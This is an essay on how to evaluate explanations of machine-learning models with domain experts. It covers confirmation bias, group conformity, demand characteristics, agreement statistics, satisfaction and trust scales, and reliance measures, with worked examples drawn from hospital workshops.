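Approval rises by 75 percentage points when an explanation shows the features the experts expect, but by only 2.5 points when it is accurate. However experienced these experts were, their approval would be almost no evidence that an explanation is accurate.

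If the experts had approved only 12 of the 40 false charts with expected features, they would clearly have noticed something, and the team should find out what it was before treating the result as a success. The experts might have compared the charts with the patients' notes and found a contradiction, which would be a real strength. Or they might have noticed that the false charts were carelessly made, with rounder numbers or a different font.

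### Writing down expectations

Before seeing the prediction or the explanation, each expert can write down the two or three features they think should matter most in the case. The cardiologist had already seen NT-proBNP ranked first when they said they would have expected it there. People easily overestimate how well they would have predicted something they already know.

The notes let the team check whether an expert's approval adds any information. If an expert approves every chart that matches their notes and rejects every chart that doesn't, the team could have predicted these judgements from the notes alone, so they are no evidence that the expert assessed the charts in any other way. Exceptions are more informative. An expert who accepts an unexpected feature may have learned something or may have invented a justification for it, and the moderator can ask for the reasoning. If experts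 disagree in their notes, the team learns that there is no single professional view for the explanation to match.

### Testing a belief about the model

Even experts who write down their expectations can conclude too much from a few convincing examples. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) describes a clinician who uses a model to diagnose metabolic disorders from scans. After seeing several maps that highlight fat in the liver, the clinician concludes that the model has learned to detect fatty liver. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and neglect evidence against it. The highlighted pixels might correspond to the medical concept, or they might only overlap with it in the examples the clinician saw.

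Their remedy is to state the belief as a rule of the form "if A, then B" and test it on many cases. A describes the cases to which the belief applies, and B what the explanation should look like in them. For the liver scans, A could be that a radiologist has outlined fat on the scan and the model predicts a disorder, and B that at least 60 percent of the map's total weight lies inside the outline. If 130 of the 200 scans that meet condition A also meet condition B, the belief holds in 65 percent of those cases, but the clinician might have seen only scans from among the 130.

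The 60 percent threshold is arbitrary, and a simple pass rate does not show how far each map falls from it. Cinà and colleagues therefore add two measures. To measure coherence, they choose a reference explanation that fits the belief and calculate the median distance of the other explanations from it. If the reference map has 70 percent of its weight inside the outline and another map has 30 percent, the distance is 0.40. A small median distance means the model's explanations are consistently close to what the clinician believes.

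The second measure, discrimination, is how well these distances separate cases that fit the belief from cases that don't. The usual score is the area under the ROC curve, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen case that fits the belief is closer to the reference than a randomly chosen case that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

The procedure can also test beliefs about combinations of features, which are easy to miss on a bar chart. In one experiment, Cinà and colleagues trained a model on artificial data whose outcomes depended on

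$$x_1x_3 - (1-x_3)x_1 + x_2$$

where $x_3$ is either 0 or 1. When $x_3$ is 0, the expression becomes $-x_1 + x_2$, so a negative value of $x_1$ raises the result. When $x_3$ is 1, it becomes $x_1 + x_2$, and the same negative value lowers it. The researchers could therefore state in advance that $x_1$ should have a positive SHAP score whenever $x_1$ was negative and $x_3$ was 0. With real data nobody knows the rule, but a practitioner can often suggest one. A nurse might say, for example, that a low heart rate is reassuring in most patients but alarming in those with a particular condition.

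Semantic match guards against drawing hasty conclusions from a few explanations, but not against unfaithful explanations. A method that always highlighted the fat would confirm the clinician's belief in all 200 scans, whatever the model had learned. The team can check for this by running the same test on a copy of the model with randomised weights. If that copy's maps match the belief just as well, the maps are no evidence that the trained model detects fatty liver.

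## How the group and the researcher shape what experts say

Experts who judge an explanation alone may approve it because it matches what they already believe. In a workshop, other people also influence their judgement. Suppose the six nurses testing the deterioration model discussed each chart aloud from the start. The most senior nurse calls the first chart clear, and two junior nurses who found it confusing agree out of deference. On the next chart, a less senior nurse speaks first and complains about the colours. The others agree and keep discussing colours, so nobody mentions that the bars are hard to interpret. All six may also praise a chart out of politeness because the developer is in front of them.

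Deference, convergence and politeness are forms of social conformity, in which participants shift their stated views towards those of a senior colleague, the group or the researcher. Anchoring can occur even when a participant is alone. For example, a nurse who has just read that the model predicts a high risk may search the patient's notes for signs of danger and reach a different judgement than she would have from the notes alone.

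### Asch's lines

The best-known experiments on conformity used a task with an obvious right answer. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, asked groups of male college students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each group had only one real participant. The others, usually seven to nine students, were working with Asch and all gave the same wrong answer aloud on 12 of the 18 comparisons. The real participant sat next to last, so he heard nearly all of their answers before giving his own.

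The 123 real participants gave wrong answers in 36.8 percent of those comparisons. Another 37 students, who wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's, were wrong in 0.7 percent. About a quarter of the real participants never gave a wrong answer, and another quarter gave wrong answers at least eight times out of 12. Textbooks tend to emphasise the conformity. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported on a review of 20 textbooks which found that 16 mentioned the 75 percent of participants who yielded at least once, but none mentioned the 95 percent who defied the majority at least once.

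Professionals judging explanations might conform either more or less than these students. A nurse looking at a SHAP chart can't see the right answer as the students could, so she has more reason to treat her colleagues' opinions as information. But colleagues rarely all make the same mistake at once, and according to FORRT's *Conformity*, a teaching resource, one ally can be enough to weaken the pressure from a majority. Familiarity made no clear difference in Asch's experiments, where participants at one of the three colleges often knew members of the majority but did not conform significantly more or less than participants elsewhere.

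Asch's majorities were the participants' equals, so his experiment doesn't measure deference to seniority. *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) cites an experiment by Kirchler and Davis in which people of higher status changed their opinions less often than people of lower status. We would expect the same pattern when a consultant and a junior doctor discuss a heat map, but the experiment is indirect evidence about hospitals.

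### Wanting the study to succeed

Participants also respond to what they think the researcher wants. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that convey a study's hypothesis to participants, including the invitation, the setting, the researcher's manner and the procedure. Orne argued that volunteers want to be "good subjects" who help the study succeed, and usually adjust their behaviour without being fully aware of it.

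His examples of compliance are informal. Acquaintances he asked to do five push-ups as a favour typically asked "Why?", while others he asked to do them as part of an experiment asked "Where?" In another trial, participants received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and after five and a half hours the experimenter gave up waiting for someone to stop. A nurse with patients waiting would probably stop much sooner. The trials had only three or four people per group, so they illustrate compliance but don't measure how common it is.

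Orne's remark about repeated tests applies more directly to workshops. He observed that when researchers give a test twice with something in between, participants can tell that their answers are supposed to change. The nurses in the example session choose an action, see a chart and choose again, which suggests that the chart should make a difference. Some of their changes may therefore be due to the procedure rather than the chart.

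Dell and colleagues measured politeness towards a developer in 450 short interviews in Bangalore, 250 with auto rickshaw drivers and 200 with students at an elite scientific institute. In the first experiment, the interviewer played the same video clip on two identical phones and said that one of them used her new video player. Of 200 people, 103 preferred the clip on the phone with her player, about 2.5 times the 41 who preferred the other, and 56 saw no difference.

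The ratio ranged from 1.7 to one, when a local interviewer spoke to students, to five to one, when a foreign interviewer spoke to rickshaw drivers through a translator. The lower result was not statistically significant on its own. The design can't separate the effect of the foreign interviewer's status from the effect of having a translator present.

In the second experiment, one clip was visibly worse, with much lower resolution and half the frame rate. The table shows how many people in each group of 50 preferred each clip.

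| Participants and interviewer | Preferred the worse clip | Preferred the better clip | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, neither clip linked to the interviewer | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers, worse clip linked to the local interviewer | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers, worse clip linked to the foreign interviewer | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students, neither clip linked to the interviewer | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students, worse clip linked to the foreign interviewer | 10 | 38 | 2 |

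The students are better evidence of how professionals would behave, because they knew about technology and had about the same social status as the interviewers. Most of them resisted the interviewer's influence when the difference between the clips was easy to see. But a practitioner usually can't see whether an attribution chart is faithful, so judging two charts is more like judging two identical clips. When the clips were identical, the students preferred the interviewer's clip by 49 to 25 across the two interviewers.

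Status may affect feedback differently in a hospital. Dell and colleagues tested only interviewers whose status was equal to or higher than the participants', whereas a cardiologist may outrank the doctoral student who built the prototype. The cardiologist might feel free to criticise the prototype, or might hold back criticism to be kind to a beginner.

Participants can give detailed reasons for a judgement that isn't independent. One student who had watched two identical clips praised the interviewer's player for its better frame rate and reduced blur. Dell and colleagues concluded that many participants really believed they had seen a difference. This happened even though the interviewer's script asked participants to be honest.

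The bias can also go the other way. Orne suspected that participants who become fully aware of what the researcher wants may try so hard to be fair that they overcorrect. A team therefore can't correct for politeness by subtracting a fixed amount from every rating.

### Anchoring on other explainers

Experts can also anchor on a consensus among language models. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a display for checking explanations of a language model's internal components. Three other language models had each explained every component, and the display grouped the phrases on which they agreed. Three interpretability researchers, working separately, compared these explanations with passages that activated the component.

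One of the three experts read the consensus before the passages. For one component the consensus was "missing", so the expert searched the passages for that idea, found few matches and marked the explanations as inadequate. Looking again later, the expert noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The expert reversed two more decisions in the same way. The other two experts formed their own idea from the passages first. Kim, Lee and colleagues saw no such bias in those two, and recommend that displays make people look at the evidence before the consensus.

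The recommendation is sensible, but three reversals by one person are weak evidence for it. The experts chose their own reading order, and the display for the later check highlighted patterns in the passages, which might have prompted the reversals regardless of reading order. None of the three experts was a domain practitioner. Still, the "missing" example shows that anchoring can make an expert too strict instead of too approving. In that case, the consensus narrowed the expert's search to literal matches. A nurse who first reads that breathing rate has the highest score might likewise check the breathing rate carefully and overlook the patient's confusion.

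### What eight dependent opinions are worth

Conformity reduces the amount of information in a panel's average rating. Suppose each of $n$ participants gives a rating equal to the average view in their profession plus an individual error with variance $\sigma^2$. If the errors of any two participants have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the panel's average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

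With independent ratings it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The panel is therefore worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent participants, a number that statisticians call the effective sample size. For eight participants and a correlation of 0.5, it is 8/(1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 1.8. Recruiting more people for the same discussion hardly helps. Eighty participants with the same correlation would be worth 1.98, and no number of them would ever be worth more than two.

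The usual margin of error hides this loss, because people who influence one another give similar ratings. If $\sigma$ is one point on a five-point scale, the ratings in the room will typically have a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Dividing this by the square root of eight gives a standard error of 0.25, but the true standard error is 0.75, so the report would look three times as precise as it is.

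Splitting the panel into separate groups adds more independent information than enlarging it. Two groups of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between them, give as much information as 3.2 independent participants. If private ratings reduced the correlation among all eight to 0.1, they would give as much as 4.7.

These figures depend on an assumed correlation, which a team can't estimate from one workshop. The team would have to run several groups on the same charts and compare the differences between groups with those within them. The correlation covers only shared errors. If eight nurses independently like a chart that nearly all nurses would like, their agreement doesn't count towards it.

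The three experts in the *DECODE* study worked separately, and combining their labels improved agreement with a reference set. On a scale from 0 to 1, each expert's session scored between 0.37 and 0.41, and all three combined scored 0.62. Most of the improvement came from replacing a classifier's guesses. The classifier had filled in the labels for components an expert hadn't inspected, and pooling replaced many of these guesses with another expert's judgement, for a net gain of 158 correct labels. Majority voting among experts who had judged the same component added only nine. One of the researchers settled the reference labels with help from a language model, so they reflect that person's reading of the categories.

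### How to read agreement statistics

Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement used for coding transcripts, can be low even when two people agree on most items, if nearly all their answers are the same. Suppose two cardiologists each approve 95 of 100 charts, and each rejects five that the other approves. They agree on 90 percent of the charts, but two people approving 95 percent at random would agree on about 90.5 percent, so kappa is about −0.05. If each had approved half the charts and they still agreed on 90 percent, kappa would be 0.8. A report should therefore give the full counts along with kappa.

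For more than two raters, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing ratings, and it can count a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026), in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, used alpha to measure agreement between raters in a study of explanations for automatic controllers, such as one that cools a greenhouse before the sun heats it. Four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists rated the explanations independently. Alpha was 0.26 for clarity, 0.14 for trust and 0.12 for accuracy. The paper calls 0.26 "moderate", but the word is less informative than the score because Kim, Lee and colleagues also use it for a kappa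 of 0.48.

Low agreement does not mean that the evaluation failed. Naagarajan and colleagues suggest that control theorists value mathematical rigour while practitioners want simple advice they can act on. If so, an average would hide the fact that the two groups need different explanations. This argument applies better to usefulness than to accuracy. An explanation can be useful to an operator but not to a theorist. If seven people can't agree on whether it is accurate, however, some of them are wrong or they understand the question differently.

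Naagarajan and colleagues also argue that experts can agree on which explanation is better without agreeing on how good each one is. In paired comparisons, experts preferred the new method's explanation of the root cause to SHAP's 71 percent of the time, and to that of LIME, another attribution method, 68 percent of the time. Experts can still disagree often with majorities like these. If two experts each independently preferred the new method in 68 percent of cases, they would make the same choice only 56 percent of the time. A standard binomial significance test also has a weakness here, because it treats every choice as independent when the panel had only seven members.

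High agreement after a discussion doesn't show that the experts are accurate. Asch's groups sometimes agreed unanimously on a wrong answer because the real participant gave in to the others. If three nurses privately find a chart clear, three find it confusing and all six call it clear after talking, kappa calculated from the later ratings measures the result of the conversation. The team should calculate agreement from the private ratings and report the later ratings separately.

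### Private ratings, Delphi and nominal groups

Private ratings before the discussion protect against deference and convergence, and comparing them with ratings taken afterward shows how much the group's views changed. Private ratings don't protect against politeness if the developer will read signed answers, or against anchoring if participants have already seen the model's prediction.

A Delphi study keeps people apart for longer. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, and a facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons. The experts can then revise their answers, usually over two or more rounds. Nobody knows which comment came from the head of department. However, reading that "seven of eight found the chart useful" also anchors people's judgments, and later rounds may converge because people dislike being the exception. The facilitator can reduce this by first circulating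 the reasons without the counts. Delphi suits specialists at different hospitals, but it takes weeks and gives the researchers little chance to watch anyone read a chart.

The nominal group technique fits into one meeting. Participants write down ideas in silence, then take turns reading out one idea at a time until all are listed. The group discusses each item only to clarify it, and then everyone ranks the items privately. This is a good way to decide which faults in a display to fix first, because a loud participant gets no more turns than a quiet one. A junior nurse may still leave out a criticism when her turn comes, so it's safer for the moderator to collect the sheets and read the ideas aloud.

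### Moderators, blinding and empty explanations

Participants can criticise a system more easily when the moderator did not build it. The moderator should also avoid calling the system "ours" or "new". When Dell and colleagues removed the phrases that linked a clip to the interviewer, 38 of 50 drivers identified the better clip. An outside moderator doesn't help much if the developer wrote the invitation and is in the room watching.

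In a blinded comparison, participants see explanations labelled only A and B, in random order, and the moderator doesn't know which is which either. Naagarajan and colleagues don't report taking these precautions in their paired comparisons. Blinding would have been difficult, because their method produces prose and an engineer who knows SHAP may recognise its usual output. A fairer test would present the content of both explanations in the same format, but it would no longer compare the displays people would use at work.

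Participants may also like an explanation just because they were given one. A team can measure this with a content-free control, which looks like an explanation but has no information about why the model made a particular prediction. For the nurses, it could be a page that lists the same five vital signs for every patient, with a note that the model compared them with past cases. Unlike a chart with swapped scores, this page contains no false information. If the nurses rate the real charts at 4.1 for usefulness and the empty pages at 3.8, the scores in the charts have added only 0.3 points.

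Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock applied similar logic to software in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*. They asked 48 people to compare pairs of prototypes, including AI chatbots, that worked identically but had cosmetic differences. Any preference within a pair must therefore come from something other than how well the prototypes work.

The empty page also gives participants the same extra minute to reconsider and the same hint that they should change their answer. If as many nurses change their decisions after an empty page as after a real chart, the scores probably didn't cause the changes. But participants who notice that a page is empty may rate it lower out of annoyance, which would make the real charts look better than they are.

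Another check that Orne devised needs no false material. Some participants act as "simulators", who get the same cues as the others but not the treatment. A hospital could give other nurses the invitation, instructions and rating sheet, but no charts, and ask them to answer as they think a participant would. If their ratings match those of the real participants, the cues alone could explain the result. Simply Psychology's *Demand Characteristics In Psychology* points out that a match doesn't prove the cues caused the result, because the real participants may not have used every cue.

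At the end of the workshop, someone outside the team should ask each participant what they thought the researchers hoped to find. Orne warned of a "pact of ignorance", in which participants hide that they guessed the purpose and researchers avoid asking, because neither wants to lose the data.

### What discussion adds

Group discussion can correct misunderstandings that private ratings can't. If four of six nurses think a long bar means a dangerous measurement, they will record sensible-looking answers to the wrong question. In a discussion, one nurse may point out that the bar shows how much the measurement affected the prediction, and the others can reconsider. Discussion can also bring in facts that only one person knows, such as that the oxygen sensors on one ward often slip off.

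Experts can disagree about the standard they are applying rather than about the case. The three experts in the *DECODE* study differed mainly in how strictly they judged whether an explanation was good enough. Kim, Lee and colleagues suggest sending borderline cases to additional experts and recording the decisions in a shared guide, so that later judgements follow the same standard.

A corrected misunderstanding and conformity look the same in the ratings, because in both cases several people move towards one person's view. The moderator can tell them apart by giving everyone a new chart after the discussion and having them privately answer a question that depends on the correction. Nurses who understood the point will answer correctly, while those who only went along with a colleague will probably repeat the original mistake.

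## Measures of explanation quality and what each one captures

Private, independent ratings guard against conformity, but they are only opinions. A nurse may sincerely find a chart helpful yet make worse decisions with it. Researchers therefore also test what people understand about a model and record what they decide with its help. A good result on one of these measures is often weak evidence about the others.

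### Satisfaction and trust scales

In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues defined explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand a system, and wrote a questionnaire to measure it. Participants rate their agreement with eight statements on a five-point scale. One statement, as reproduced in *Features of Explainability* (2022), is "This explanation of how the app works is useful to my goals". Studies such as *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) and *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) still use the questionnaire.

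A satisfaction questionnaire may ask clinicians whether they agree that the explanation shows how accurate the system is. A SHAP chart doesn't show this, so a clinician who understands the chart should disagree, and one who misreads it can end up with a higher satisfaction score.

The original validation gives little reason to rely on the scale with professionals. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers which draft statements were essential or useful. They call these people "domain practitioners", but nearly all were computer scientists, engineers or other researchers. Eight students and junior researchers then used the scale to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30. This difference is large but missed the usual threshold for significance (p < 0.08).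 The current scale has eight five-point items and a maximum score of 40, so the eight raters apparently used a different version.

Hoffman and colleagues also proposed a trust scale, which includes the statement that the user can count on the system to be correct all the time. A nurse who knows that the model misses one deterioration in ten should disagree, so a perfect trust score would be a warning sign. Another statement concerns the system's speed. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Stumpf, Teso and Daly warn that this questionnaire tends to include concepts other than trust.

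People's reports of how much they rely on a system only moderately predict what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often participants followed the AI's advice, accounting for about 18 percent of the variation. It accounted for 7 percent of the variation in how often they used the explanations.

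The System Causability Scale, which Andreas Holzinger and colleagues proposed in 2020 with medicine in mind, has ten statements that users rate from 1 to 5. The researcher adds up the ratings and divides by 50, so scores range from 0.2 to 1. One statement is that the explanations helped the user to understand causality. Rewarding agreement with this statement is risky when the explanation is an attribution chart, because a doctor who mistakes a SHAP score for the effect of a treatment would agree strongly.

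### Perceived clarity and usefulness

Instead of a full scale, many workshops use single questions such as "How clear was this explanation?" and "How useful was it?" Participants' answers to these questions can be closely correlated, even though clarity and usefulness are different qualities.

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Painting the Black Box White*, showed 44 cardiology residents and specialists 20 heart traces, each with a diagnosis and a written explanation that supposedly came from an AI system. A cardiologist had written the explanations and made eight of the 20 incorrect or not fully relevant to the case. Participants rated how comprehensible, appropriate and useful each explanation was. The researchers told them that "appropriate" included being plausible and correct.

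The three ratings correlated with one another at 0.80 to 0.86. Their average differed very little between correct and incorrect explanations, and the difference was not significant, even though the readers could have checked each explanation against the heart trace in front of them. The incorrect explanations came only with medium and difficult cases, so the result may not hold for obvious mistakes.

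By the usual statistical standard, the ratings were excellent. Researchers often defend a questionnaire with Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether its items move together. For $k$ items with an average correlation of $\bar r$, it is approximately

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

With three items and an average correlation of 0.83, alpha is about 0.93, the value that Cabitza and colleagues report. But items also correlate when people rate them all from one general impression, which psychologists call a halo effect. Although a high alpha shows that a scale is consistent, neither it nor high agreement between raters shows that the ratings track the quality of the explanation.

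*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) reports a study in which 166 people compared two kinds of explanation for fake-review detection. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, and decision support and trust at about 0.96. The researchers point to halo effects. Separate workshop averages for clarity, trust and usefulness may likewise reflect a single overall impression.

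Ratings can separate some qualities of an explanation. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed ratings of 30 explanations by 206 people. Ratings of feasibility, consistency and trust largely rose and fell together, while ratings of complexity followed a different pattern. The patterns also varied with participants' medical background (p = 0.016) and machine-learning experience (p = 0.030), but neither result meets the threshold of 0.008 obtained by dividing 0.05 by the six background variables tested. A real difference would matter to anyone bringing a scale developed with lay people into a hospital.

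### Predicting the model's output

Evaluators can test comprehension directly by showing participants new cases and asking what the model will predict. Stumpf and colleagues distinguish this from perceived understanding, which a questionnaire can measure with a statement such as "I can predict how the model will behave". They recommend collecting both, to find out whether people who think they understand the model really do.

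The score is the share of the model's outputs that a participant predicts correctly, and it can be high even if the participant doesn't understand the model. Suppose a model diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly, and a nurse who knows nothing about the model gives her own diagnosis as her prediction. If she is always right about the patients, she will score 80 percent overall but zero on the 20 patients the model gets wrong. Understanding the model matters most for those 20, so the team should report the score on them separately.

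A second problem arises if participants can see the explanation while they predict the model's output, as in one of the seminar's suggested designs. SHAP scores and the starting value add up to the prediction, so participants can total the bars without learning what the model would predict for the next patient. To measure what participants have learned, the team can show explanations during practice and remove them for the test.

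An explanation can also raise approval without improving comprehension, or the reverse. Domnich and colleagues cite one experiment in which counterfactual explanations raised satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve people's predictions, and another in which they improved people's understanding of the model but did not reliably raise trust.

### Finding the model's faults

Developers sometimes want practitioners to find errors in a model so that they can correct it. Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar outlined a study in which medical experts would check a tumour classifier on 20 images. They suggested including three errors, because the experts might quickly lose trust in the system if there were many more. One group of experts would correct the model without seeing explanations. The developers would then retrain the model on each group's corrections and compare the results.

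If the AI's outputs for three of 20 images are wrong, an expert who accepts every output is right 85 percent of the time, and one who rejects every output finds all three errors. The team should report both the share of errors the expert found and the share of correct outputs the expert rejected. An expert who finds two of the three errors and rejects four of the 17 correct outputs has a detection rate of 67 percent and a false-alarm rate of 24 percent.

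Three errors are very few for judging an individual, because the person's detection rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. The errors may also all be of one kind. Someone who is good at spotting a misplaced tumour outline may not notice that a model depends on the make of the scanner.

### Decision accuracy and time

Decision accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct. It is much closer than a rating to what an organisation wants, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 16 of the 22 experiments they reviewed measured it. But it counts all errors equally, whether a nurse calls a doctor unnecessarily or misses a patient's deterioration. If the consequences of errors differ this much, the team should weight the errors before comparing conditions.

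Time per decision is easy to record but hard to interpret. An explanation may save time by directing people to the right evidence or by leading them to stop looking. Measuring times separately for correct and incorrect advice helps distinguish the two. If participants become ten seconds faster in both cases, and accept wrong advice as readily as right advice, they are probably checking less. Practice also makes people faster, so a group that sees explanations only in the second half of a session will tend to look more efficient with them.

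### Confidence and its calibration

People are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. A nurse who is 90 percent confident on average but chooses the right action 70 percent of the time is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

A gap of zero is not enough. Suppose two nurses each get seven of ten decisions right. One reports 70 percent confidence every time. The other reports 85 percent on the seven right decisions and 35 percent on the three wrong ones, which also averages 70 percent. Only the second nurse's confidence gives a colleague any idea which decisions to check. The Brier score captures this difference:

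$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence in decision $i$, from 0 to 1, and $o_i$ is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. The first nurse scores 0.21 and the second about 0.05.

Many studies record only whether confidence rises, but a rise is not in itself an improvement. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked participants to rate their confidence on a seven-point scale before and after receiving advice. They write that explanations increased the rise in confidence, but their results table shows the opposite, an average rise of 0.19 without explanations and 0.06 with them. Even if the discrepancy were corrected, the change alone would not show whether participants had become better judges of their own decisions.

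### Appropriate reliance

Following advice is useful only when the advice is better than the decision it replaces. Schemmer and colleagues therefore record each person's own decision first, then show the advice and record the final decision. They leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice. Two kinds of case remain, and each has its own measure:

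$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switches to correct advice}}{\text{cases with a wrong first decision and correct advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{refusals of wrong advice}}{\text{cases with a right first decision and wrong advice}}$$

Suppose a test produces 20 cases in which participants are initially wrong and the AI is right, and 10 in which they are initially right and the AI is wrong. If relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are both 60 percent, participants gain 12 correct decisions by switching and lose four by accepting wrong advice. If a different explanation led to 80 percent relative AI reliance and 20 percent relative self-reliance, they would gain 16 and lose eight. The net gain is eight both times, so comparing accuracy would not reveal any difference between the explanations.

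In the first case, participants switch 60 percent of the time when the advice is right and 40 percent of the time when it is wrong, so they have some ability to tell good advice from bad. In the second, they switch 80 percent of the time either way, which shows no such ability. Their accuracy holds up only because this test had twice as many cases where switching could help as cases where it could hurt. With ten cases of each kind, the first explanation would produce a net gain of two correct answers and the second would produce no net gain.

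Simpler measures can make the second explanation look like a success. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the user adopts the system's answer. In the example, this fraction is 53 percent for the first explanation and 80 percent for the second. A developer who wanted people to use the system more would probably choose the second.

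Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures with 200 crowd workers who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Some saw only the AI's advice, and others also saw the words that had influenced it. The AI was normally right 86 percent of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. The explanations raised relative AI reliance from 29.6 to 38.9 percent (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance barely changed, from 71.9 to 69.5 percent.

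Without explanations, participants switched in 29.6 percent of cases when the advice was right and 28.1 percent when it was wrong. The researchers took these participants' high self-reliance as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice, but the similar rates suggest they were mostly just reluctant to change their minds. With explanations, the rates were 38.9 and 30.6 percent, which suggests some ability to tell right advice from wrong, although the researchers didn't test that difference directly. Participants were still not significantly more accurate after the advice than they were alone.

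*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar split in a later experiment. Explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, which is not a significant difference. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

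According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), recording the first decision also lets researchers calculate how well someone could have done by combining their own judgement and the advice in the best possible way. They can then compare the person's results with that limit. But recording a first decision makes the study less realistic, because many professionals see the model's output before they have formed a view. Participants who have committed to an answer may also be more willing to defend it than they would be at work.

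### Deletion AUC

Some teams avoid these difficulties by computing a score without human participants. Deletion AUC is a common choice for attributions. The software removes features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's output after each removal. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{f_{k-1}+f_k}{2}$$

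where $n$ is the number of features and $f_k$ is the output after $k$ removals. A lower score is better, because the output should fall quickly if the explanation has ranked the most influential features first.

In the earlier risk model with features A and B, an explanation that ranks A first produces the sequence 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and an AUC of 0.275. Ranking B first produces 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 and an AUC of 0.325. The first explanation scores better because its AUC is lower.

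This test measures faithfulness. Its weakness is that a model may react oddly to inputs with parts missing. The score depends only on the order of the features and the model's response, so a well-labelled chart, an unreadable one and a list in a language the nurse doesn't speak all get 0.275 if they rank A first. In an experiment with fraud analysts, computed scores did not predict how the analysts rated the explanations.

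Deletion AUC is still worth calculating before a workshop, and Stumpf and colleagues also recommend checking faithfulness before any test with users.

### Attempts at a standard

The Dagstuhl report is one of the more practical attempts to standardise these measures. It defines each criterion, specifies whether the evidence should come from the model or from people, and separates self-reports from observed behaviour. Standardisation is needed because researchers have no common, precise definition of a good explanation, as *Explanation User Interfaces* notes. In a preliminary review presented at the seminar, Timo Speith found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations in 160 publications.

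However, the report presents only plans for experiments, not results. It doesn't establish that any questionnaire works for radiologists or fraud analysts, and it describes scales for self-reported understanding as underexplored. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) proposes another questionnaire. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) describes a preregistered validation of an older trust scale for use with AI. The validation was done in an online experiment, so it can't show how the scale performs with professionals at work.

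Behavioural measures have the same gap, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers. Terms also differ between studies. When someone starts with a wrong answer and adopts correct advice, Schemmer and colleagues count it as correct AI reliance, but in another scheme in the review, this is "beneficial over-reliance". Anyone comparing two studies therefore has to check the formulas.

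### What fits into two hours

A team can collect nearly all of these measures in two hours with six or eight practitioners, but few of the results will support a claim that the explanation caused an improvement. To support that claim, the team needs a control group that sees the same predictions without explanations.

| Measure | Use in a two-hour workshop | Claim that requires a control group |
|---|---|---|
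| Satisfaction, trust, clarity and usefulness | A starting point for discussion; report each person's answers | The explanation raised the ratings, not the prediction or the novelty of the system |
| Predicting the model's output | Good for finding misunderstandings; ten short cases are enough | People learned about the model from the explanation |
| Finding faults | Good for learning which faults people can see, and how they look for them | Explanations help people to find more faults |
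| Accuracy and time | A rehearsal for an experiment; thinking aloud distorts the times | Decisions become better or faster |
| Calibration of confidence | Individual cases of confident error, to discuss afterwards | Explanations make confidence a better guide to accuracy |
| Reliance | Individual cases in which someone gave up a right answer, and why | Explanations change how often people follow right or wrong advice |
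| Deletion AUC | None; calculate it beforehand | None, since it involves no people |

The seminar's plan for an intensive-care study shows what a control involves. Nurses would first decide alone which patient to admit. One group would then see only the AI's recommendation, and two others would also see one of two kinds of explanation. The AI would be right in 80 percent of cases, and the researchers would report results separately for right and wrong recommendations.

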